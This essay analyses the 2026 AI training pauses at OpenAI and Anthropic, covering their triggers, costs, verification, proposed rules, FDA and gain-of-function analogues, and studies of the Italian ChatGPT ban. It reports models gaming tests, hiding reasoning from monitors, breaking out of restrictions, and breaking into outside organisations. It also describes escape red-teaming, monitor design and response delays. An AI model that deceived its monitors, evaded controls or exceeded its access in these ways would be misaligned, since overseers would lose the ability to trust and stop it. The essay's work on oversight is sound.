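A developer that withholds a model from general release still has the model. Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported alarm inside both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the article, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

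The sources had two main technical worries. A capable model may learn to cheat on its tests or get around its restrictions during reinforcement learning. The most advanced internal models also reportedly conceal their reasoning or write explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

The second worry affects the criteria for ending a pause. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's actions and internal activity as well as its written reasoning, so they don't rely solely on the model explaining itself honestly. But if a developer holds back a run until it has "more evidence of alignment", a model that has learned to look well behaved could supply some of that evidence without being any safer.

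Mills's sources show that these disputes exist, but not how many employees share the fears. The sources are anonymous, the two companies employ thousands of people, and the most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a journalist.

Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow or hold back releases even when this was costly. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic is right about internal models, but the same point limits what its own hold on general release can achieve, because its staff can still use a new model. However, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for research on its successors.

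Developers can also restrict internal use in steps. IT Brief New Zealand describes how OpenAI restricted its own staff's use of a model built for long tasks after unauthorised behaviour, then restored limited access. Business Today's *Stop training new models* mentions another option under discussion, offering the strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Outsiders would get some of the benefit without access to everything the models can do.

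### What the pauses found and repaired

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and notified the affected maintainers and suppliers.

It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

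The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software, so the finding mattered well beyond OpenAI. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, when nobody knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version until they heard from OpenAI.

OpenAI could have looked for these flaws without pausing its training, so the findings are a result of the red-teaming. The pause kept the affected models from training or using tools while the flaws remained open. It may also have freed staff and chips for the search, and it gave the company a strong commercial reason to finish quickly. OpenAI could also block a route in its own network without waiting for a supplier to fix the flaw.

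OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These notices resulted from a review that began after the July break-in, not from either training pause. The organisations were not necessarily all harmed, but their number suggests that the incidents behind the pauses were part of a much wider problem.

The August measures had their first known test within five weeks. OpenAI had introduced detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false; otherwise they had to pause the activity. In September the monitors raised an alert when a model bypassed its internet restrictions, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after acknowledging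 the alert.

If that alert belonged to the most serious class, the response took five times as long as the rule allowed. So the August work seems to have improved detection more than the ability to stop a run. A company that relies on monitoring instead of a pause needs both.

### What they cost

In August, OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it published was for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the share varies substantially between workloads.

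With a fixed number of chips, that means a company that could run 120 units of inference without monitoring can run only 100 with it, a loss of one sixth. Over a year, the loss equals two months of inference, about four times the length of the two-week pause. The effect on training is smaller because training also includes the calculations that adjust the weights, which this figure does not cover. Even so, the permanent safeguards may take away more computing time than the pause in which OpenAI introduced them.

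Anthropic moved technical employees to safety, security and alignment projects and began setting up new computing systems to protect model weights from theft. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to commercial and internal launches. The available accounts don't include the number of employees moved or the revenue lost. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement, but its share price is a poor measure of the cost because its valuation had already fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion amid a wider sell-off in AI stocks.

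Amodei describes the drawback of the delay mainly as lost time. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. He also puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that range.

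These are probably upper limits. Anthropic postponed one stage of one model and could keep improving its existing models while it waited. If the extra security prevents theft of the weights, it may even preserve part of the lead. But delaying pretraining also delays every later stage for that model, so the company can't recover the time simply by putting more people on post-training.

The effect of OpenAI's pauses is harder to measure in weeks of lost lead. Astra's rollout began on 3 September, but OpenAI had not published an earlier target date, so the length of any delay is unknown. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also overlapped, so adding their lengths would count some of the lost time twice.

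### What competitors released meanwhile

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI resumed training. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding agent index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google disclosed in September that it had also had a safety incident, in which Gemini broke into three companies during a cyber test in May.

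Google kept releasing models during the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, but this doesn't show that the pauses helped it gain ground. Google had probably been developing these models for months, and OpenAI and Anthropic also released models between their own pauses. To learn whether rivals speed up or slow down in response to a pause, researchers would need to know when the rivals started their next training runs and how much computing power they used, information that companies rarely publish.

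Amodei argues for acting alone even when others do not immediately follow, because he believes safety practices spread through the labour market. Anthropic asks new recruits who were attracted by one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. By this reasoning, a six-week delay may influence other developers enough to justify giving up part of a lead.

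The events of 2026 provide little evidence on whether one company's pause leads others to pause. Anthropic disclosed its summer halt less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its own pause, but each had recently discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations, which would be reason enough to stop. Axios reports that all the frontier companies signed a letter about pacing the frontier, but signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than delaying a training run.

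OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company had to prepare for the same kind of development happening elsewhere. A developer that believes this has a reason to move quickly and avoid long pauses. It may want to stop long enough to repair a known fault but resume before answering broader questions about alignment.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

The main objection to these records is that they depend on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI chose what to stop, decided when it had met its exit criterion, and reported the dates afterwards. Anthropic did much the same. A company could exaggerate a pause to reassure legislators, or describe an ordinary scheduling problem as a safety measure.

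The repairs are also difficult to verify. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. These evaluators had unusual access, so the public has even less basis for judging the repairs. Their review was separate from the September pause, so it does not confirm that OpenAI had met its exit criterion by 1 October.

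NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes Altman's promise to be as transparent as possible, with exceptions such as flaws that OpenAI's agents had found at other companies. Those companies should decide whether to disclose the flaws. This is a good reason to keep technical details private, at least until somebody has repaired the flaws, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, in its August statement, gave no dates for the two-week pause. OpenAI also said in the statement that it intended to involve outside organisations and share more of what it learned.

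Amodei says Anthropic has begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check the announced dates of a pause against records of the company's chip use. Confirming a repair takes more work because someone has to repeat the original attack to see whether it still works.

The delay in Anthropic's pretraining is harder to verify, because there was no running activity to stop. An evaluator would have to establish that the company could have started in November. Large training runs can also slip because chips arrive late or data is not ready, and those delays look the same from outside. Planning documents written before the decision would be better evidence than an essay published after it. Anthropic's stock market listing may help a little, since investors could sue over a knowingly false statement about something so important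 to its business.

Some of the claims are easier to check. Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw and issued new versions, so OpenAI is not the only source for that finding. Anyone can also see whether Anthropic makes a new model available to ordinary customers, though any dispute would probably be about what counts as new. Anthropic updated both Fable and Mythos in the months before the hold, and it could describe another update as an improvement to an existing model rather than a new release.

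## Rules and proposals: what must hold during a pause

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly set the terms of their own pauses in 2026. Researchers had tried to work out such terms in 2023, and laws and company policies now include some of what they proposed.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work. They all study the capability and add precautions, and they resume only when they reach safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or a law. If all developers pause, the leading one doesn't lose its lead. But rivals who agree to stop work together may break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett see as a major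 obstacle. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, deals with models that customers already use. Besides shutting a model down, a developer can limit who can use it, how often, for what purposes and with which functions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare these measures in advance, warn business customers that such measures are possible, and keep control over access. A developer cannot take these measures once it has published the model's weights.

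### A trigger fixed in advance

A company has a strong reason to set the bar high if it decides what would make a model too dangerous only after seeing that the model is promising. Publishing the trigger beforehand at least lets outsiders see when the company changes it.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to Astra in August 2026 as a precaution, because it could not rule out critical cyber skills. The framework offered less guidance on what to do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of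 the 2025 version, had objected that it did not specify the responses to Critical thresholds. Within two weeks of the finding about Astra, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios.

Some triggers depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead. Both positions have some merit, since withholding a model achieves little when people can get a similar one elsewhere, and a developer without a lead has no spare time to use. But if every company's trigger depends on its rivals, one careless release can weaken them all. And when each company estimates its own lead, outsiders can't tell whether it really has one.

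Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories define their own measurable tiers of risk and may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The chapter lists staged access, starting with vetted users, as one possible mitigation.

OpenAI suggested a more uniform trigger in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. An outside evaluator could check perplexity fairly easily by running models on the same hidden text. But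 perplexity measures general ability rather than danger, and a model can become much better at hacking through post-training or new tools without predicting ordinary text any better. Detecting dangerous capabilities would therefore depend heavily on the other evaluations.

### How firmly companies promise to pause

In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published scores for 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argues that a company should commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't achieve the safeguards that a risk requires. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Amazon scored only 25% on halting development.

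Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the benchmark was demanding, but most companies could have scored much higher by using practices that already existed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This matters for pausing because a company that hasn't defined unacceptable risk can't tell when it has reached it.

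The scores measure what companies have written, which may be a poor guide to what they will do. OpenAI paused in 2026 under a framework that was vague about how the company would respond to a Critical threshold. Anthropic, which had the highest score, weakened its commitment to pause about two months after the evaluation. Written commitments are useful mainly if companies face consequences for breaking or changing them.

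### A scope that includes internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, explains how withholding a release can hide risks that the release might have exposed. When a model is public, customers, academics and journalists can notice if it misbehaves, and governments know roughly what it can do. If the developer keeps the model inside the company, it may still write software, run experiments and help to train its successor, but only the company's staff can watch. Stix and colleagues fear that a model with harmful goals could pass them on to later models or gain lasting control of the company's computers, and that a company could use its models to build up far more power than anyone outside realises.

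A model used inside a company may also have access to more sensitive systems than it would have as a product. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from IT之家, notes that OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure.

Developers answer that they can control internal use in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each transition. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model, because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment. It monitors frontier models across most internal settings and in every internal deployment that uses tools. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) extends safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment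 of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Developers also have a good reason not to stop internal use altogether, since their staff can't study or secure a model they aren't allowed to run. But these arrangements address the danger of careless internal use better than the lack of outside observers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the reviewers still belong to OpenAI or its parent organisation.

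Under Amodei's proposals of November 2026, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The Code of Practice refers to development and use as well as sale. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, so its power over a model that a company never sells is less certain.

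Checking internal use should be technically straightforward for anyone with access, because a company's servers can record which account or program calls a model and how many chips it uses. If a pause covers internal use, an evaluator should find almost no calls beyond those the rules permit. Comparing these records with total chip use would help reveal unrecorded jobs.

### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

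Amodei's proposed speed limit would restrict an especially important internal use of AI by requiring developers, under US law, to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which it may lengthen. The Greek article *Anthropic* (2026), in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, adds that regulators could extend the legal period. It also quotes Amodei as saying the wait is meant to stop AI research from accelerating out of control, keep people involved, and allow longer safety tests and better protection.

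Such a wait delays research by less than its full length, because the developer can keep using its previous model. Suppose research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of w days, the developer does work that would have taken w/g days with the new model, so it loses w × (1 − 1/g) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Lost with a 14-day wait | Lost with a 60-day wait | Lost with a 90-day wait |
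|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and a large effect if models start to transform research. It also limits how quickly models can be used to build better models. If each model has to wait before it helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait at most about six, and a 90-day wait at most about four.

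How much a new model currently speeds up research is uncertain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports METR's estimate that capability on well-specified tasks inside Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic used several models over that period, so the newest one alone probably adds much less than a doubling, and a 14-day wait probably delays the company's research by only a few days.

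This supports a complaint by Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that even a 90-day wait permits a good deal of acceleration. But a rule that imposes little burden now and becomes much stricter if AI transforms research may be easier to pass than a general slowdown, and regulators could lengthen the wait later.

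The definition of "significantly" may matter more than the number of days. A developer could improve its model in steps too small to start a new waiting period. To prevent this, rules would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor. They would also need to define when training ends, because developers often keep adjusting a model after they start using it.

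### Secured weights

Someone who steals a model's weights during a pause is not bound by the pause. The theft can also eliminate the lead that gave the developer time to stop, and it prevents the developer from restricting the model later.

Signatories of the Code of Practice must protect a model from insiders and from outsiders, including criminals. The duty lasts until they publish the weights or securely delete them, so it continues through a pause in training, use or release. The Code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

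During its winter delay, Anthropic replaced some outside software with its own and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. A better test of security would be to hire skilled attackers, give them a realistic budget, and see whether they can copy a harmless file stored with the same protection as the weights.

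### Continued monitoring and incident reporting

Most pauses leave some models running, either for customers or for permitted research. People still have to watch these models and be able to stop them quickly.

OpenAI has built a control room that, IT之家 reports, can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a staff order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so individual research teams don't have to build their own. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a run. The control would have shortened that time substantially only if the delay was in carrying out the order. If staff spent the time deciding what to do, the company also needs a deadline for that decision. An evaluator could trigger an unannounced false alarm and time both the decision and the shutdown.

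The Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Under the Code, a company must send its first report to the authorities within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Senate Bill 53 generally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

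Those deadlines suit harm that has already happened, but during a pause near misses may be more informative. If a model gets through one layer of isolation and a second layer stops it, nobody is harmed, but the developer learns that the first layer doesn't work. Evaluators should see such cases even if the public doesn't. Otherwise the developer could meet its conditions for resuming without evaluators seeing the best evidence against it.

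### Safety work that may go on

In Gan's model of a pause, most of the benefit comes from safety research that continues while capability research stops. A complete halt would prevent new dangers for a while but leave the developer no better prepared when it ended.

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts security, alignment and other safety work, which can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability research, and that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. The objection is strong because much research fits both descriptions. For example, training a model to notice errors in its own reasoning so that people can trust it more may also make it a better programmer.

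The company's stated purpose is therefore a weak test. A stricter rule would limit where the company could use the results. Researchers could improve the paused model's self-checking, but the company couldn't use the technique in a more capable model until the pause ended. To check this, evaluators could keep a register of permitted projects and compare it with the training recipe for the next model. The rule would also delay some safety techniques that are most useful in the next model, so the evaluators would need the power to approve exceptions.

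### Continuity for people who depend on the service

Pausing or withdrawing a working service can harm people who have no part in the danger. A clinic may have organized its appointments around a model, and some people come to depend on one for company or support.

The measures in *Deployment Corrections* let a developer respond more narrowly, for example by turning off a model's ability to run code but keeping ordinary conversation, or by refusing new customers while existing ones move to something else. Business customers can prepare if their contracts mention these possibilities. An older, safer model can serve as a replacement if the developer keeps it available and customers have tested whether it works for them.

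Looking after people who rely on a model is one of the least developed conditions in the current texts. The Code of Practice lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model among a provider's possible responses, but doesn't set out how the provider should look after these users. A regulator could ask providers for a continuity plan in advance and test it by moving a small group of willing customers to the replacement for a day.

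### An exit criterion

A pause needs a condition for ending as well as one for starting. If a company promises to resume when it is satisfied, nobody else can check whether that condition has been met. A legislator can choose an event that everyone can observe but that has little to do with whether the system is safe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is open to this criticism. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Everyone would know when Congress had passed the regulations, but how safe it was to resume would depend on what they required.

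According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI's proposal for shared standards says the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Developers could give a model a chance to cheat and measure how often monitors catch it. A passing result might require monitors to catch at least 99% of attempts, including kinds of attempts the developer had not used in training.

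Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that any such test is good enough. They argue that scientists don't know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. Their objection is much stronger when the pause is over a model's possible hidden goals than when it is over a security hole in a network, because the company can repair the hole and check the repair by attacking the network again.

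Their argument suggests that an exit criterion for alignment should be harder to meet than one for a software repair, though it doesn't show that companies should pause without any exit criterion. The criterion should also specify what happens if the company fails to meet it. Otherwise, as the pause gets longer and commercial pressure grows, the easiest solution will be to change the criterion.

### Outside verification

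Amodei wants evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" inside every frontier company. He compares this to bank supervision, where officials examine a bank's records without waiting for it to publish them. According to thezvi, the companies have so far given evaluators less access than that promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets. He also asks who would audit a company's risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. Anthropic has a framework for complying with California's law as well as its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and he worries that a company might use one document for the law and another for its real decisions.

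Even without special access, outsiders sometimes have a little evidence. Anthropic had already disclosed in its stock market prospectus of 26 October, under risks to investors, that it had chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Even Tech Trenches, which is otherwise very critical of Anthropic, accepts this as a reason to believe the delay was real. But the prospectus doesn't help outsiders judge whether the company has done enough to resume.

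Verification also needs consequences for violations. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the requirement covers and far less for the leading ones, so the fine will probably deter them less than the publicity. Amodei has proposed a power to block training, which would be a much stronger sanction. However, Tech Trenches describes how, in October, Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill with a much weaker sanction. Under that bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI therefore wants to judge Anthropic by which bills it supports.

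### Two older pauses

Regulators have paused other dangerous work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a clinical hold, which delays or suspends a trial of a new drug. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments that might make viruses more dangerous to mammals.

| Condition | FDA clinical hold | Gain-of-function funding pause |
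|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Grounds set in advance, such as unreasonable and significant risk to participants | No fixed trigger; it followed several laboratory accidents |
| Scope | One trial or all trials of a drug | New federal funding for work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses; a voluntary pause for other such work |
| Secured material | The company stays responsible for its drug supplies | Existing laboratory security rules |
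| Monitoring | The company keeps reporting serious side effects | Ordinary grant reports |
| Permitted work | Laboratory work and analysis to correct the problem | Study of natural viruses; exempted projects |
| Continuity | Patients stop treatment unless the FDA allows it for their safety | Exemptions for urgent public health or security needs |
| Exit | The company corrects the problem and the FDA agrees | A new review policy, with no deadline |
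| Outside check | The FDA decides and can inspect | Agencies controlled their own grants but not private work |

The FDA's clinical hold meets almost every condition on the list. Unless participants face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold. After ordering one, it has 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. The company can't resume until the FDA agrees, but the FDA has to answer within 30 days of receiving a complete response. If all the trials of a drug stay on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

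By default, no new patients may start the drug during a pause, and existing patients should come off it. AI companies might not choose this default. The FDA can allow some patients to continue if stopping would endanger them, but the company can't keep patients on the drug for convenience or because they would be disappointed to stop.

An AI regulator couldn't copy this directly. A trial has a limited number of known patients, each with a doctor, while an AI service may have hundreds of millions of users the company knows little about, so the regulator would have to make exceptions for types of use, such as medical software that has no tested replacement. Drug companies also have patents, which make it harder for a rival to take over a product while its trial is on hold. AI developers have less protection of this kind, so a company could lose more of its market if its model alone were put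 on hold.

The funding pause shows how hard it is to define dangerous research. It applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* (McNeil, New York Times, 2017) reports that the pause halted 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. So many exemptions could mean that the original definition was too broad, or that officials gave in too easily. Either way, they show that a pause needs a procedure for exceptions from the first day, because researchers and officials will disagree about which work protects the public.

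The pause lasted 38 months because it could not end until a new policy was in place. Advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its review system in December 2017. An AI pause that waited for legislation could face similar delays, and few developers have a lead close to 38 months.

The NIH depended on a grant holder to report on research that fell just outside the pause. In 2016 it decided that the pause didn't cover bat coronavirus research by EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because it didn't expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous. It required EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly.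 EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its 2018 progress report.

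## Natural experiments: what happened when access was cut off

A provider planning a pause needs to know what its users will do without the service. A sudden loss of access is better evidence of this than a comparison between people who use an AI system and people who don't. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of how language models affect software development, explains that the decision to adopt a tool may depend on skill, motivation or the demands of a project, which also affect how much a person produces. This is much less of a problem when access is cut off suddenly, because the users did not choose to lose it and had little time to prepare.

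### How the comparison works

Researchers need a second group that kept its access. They measure both groups before and after the cut-off and calculate

effect = (affected group after − before) − (unaffected group after − before).

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose the number of Italian programmers who publish code on a given day falls from 24 in 100 to 20 in 100 after a ban, while the number in France, which has no ban, falls from 23 to 22. Subtracting France's fall of 1 from Italy's fall of 4 gives an estimated effect of 3 fewer programmers per 100.

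This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost access. A strike or local holiday in Italy during the same week would spoil it. Researchers therefore often run a placebo test, in which they pretend the ban began in some earlier week. If they find an "effect" then too, something other than the ban is causing the result.

The estimate is also an average over everyone in the affected country, including people who never used the service and people who got round the ban. If only one in ten Italian programmers lost the tool, an average fall of 3 per 100 means a fall of 30 per 100 among those who did. That is more than the 24 per 100 who were active before the ban, so either many more than one in ten depended on the tool or the estimate is partly noise.

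### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority announced that it would block the service from the next day. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Italians regained access in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, to study the first days of the ban. GitHub records the time of every change, and much of its activity is public. The sample had 8,193 users, of whom 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The preferred measure of output was the release, a finished version of a program that other people can download.

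Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change in those two days, and neither group showed one over the next three working days.

The 50% figure is uncertain because it rests on little data. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, and at the average rate they would have published releases on about 46 user-days in those two days. A 50% fall is therefore only about 23 missing user-days, and the 95% confidence interval is a fall of about 9% to 91%. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If users and non-users of ChatGPT publish at the same rate, the total could halve only if at least half the group depended on ChatGPT, even if all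 of those people stopped publishing. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, did not fall significantly.

The evidence that people got around the ban is better. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Italian Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on a 0-to-100 scale on the first working day, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by about 9% through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, but hardly changed through ordinary ones.

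Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that releases fell because programmers spent time getting round the ban. This fits the quick recovery, but setting up a VPN should not take two working days. Many companies prohibit VPNs on their machines, which could explain why only users with an organisation seemed to be affected. But those users would then have lost access for longer than two days, so their output should not have recovered so quickly unless they managed without ChatGPT or used another tool.

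### The later study and why it differs

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the ban again with a larger sample and reached a different conclusion in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

| | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Working days compared | Two before and two after, then three and three | Four before and four after |
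| Main measures | Releases | Any productive work that day; suggested code changes that project owners accepted |
| Main division of users | With or without an organisation | More or less experienced |
| Main result | Releases halved for two days among users with an organisation | Less experienced users did more and better work; experienced users closed fewer issues |

For less experienced users, the chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points. The average was between 23% and 25%, depending on the measure, so this was a relative increase of 8% or 9%. The increase peaked two days after the ban took effect. The measure of accepted code changes rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6%.

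Experienced users produced about as much as before. Their chance of closing an issue (a reported fault or other task on a project's list) fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0%, but this drop was only borderline statistically significant.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest two reasons beginners might do better without ChatGPT. One is that its answers contained mistakes that beginners could not spot. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The other is that ChatGPT was a distraction. It may have helped with closing issues, which is more routine work. They cannot separate the two explanations because GitHub does not record who used ChatGPT or what they asked it.

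The later study is more careful. Placebo tests on the week before the ban and the week before Easter 2022 produced no similar pattern, and the results did not depend on any single comparison country. The rise in accepted changes and one of the three measures of output remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. But the direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the rise in accepted changes is nearly half of the average, which is again very large for a group in which many people may not have used ChatGPT.

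Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count. People publish releases on about 2% of days and do some productive work on about 23%, so even a large fall in releases could barely change the broader measure. The first study also found no significant change in its own broader measures. The studies also differ in how they divide users, how many days they cover and their sample size. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since both studies tested several outcomes in several groups. In the first study, for example, users with few followers seemed to produce less during the ban, which is hard to reconcile with beginners producing more.

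Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the later paper supersedes the earlier one, so the 50% figure should not be used to estimate what users lose when an AI system disappears. Both studies cover at most the first few days of a four-week ban. That period is too short to show, for instance, whether people who had relied on ChatGPT had lost skill.

The ban also removed only ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, remained available, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. *Beyond Code* cites a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. An Italian programmer who lost ChatGPT but kept Copilot may have lost the less useful of the two.

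### Countries without official access

The Italian ban ended after four weeks, but some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, had no official access to ChatGPT in the first place. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimates how often scientists there used it anyway, based on the wording of their papers.

Among 15,299 papers posted online before peer review, estimated use was 2.2 percentage points higher in countries without access, after adjusting for month and research field. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.8 points. In a smaller "clean" sample of 2,220 papers, the estimate was 2.1 points lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

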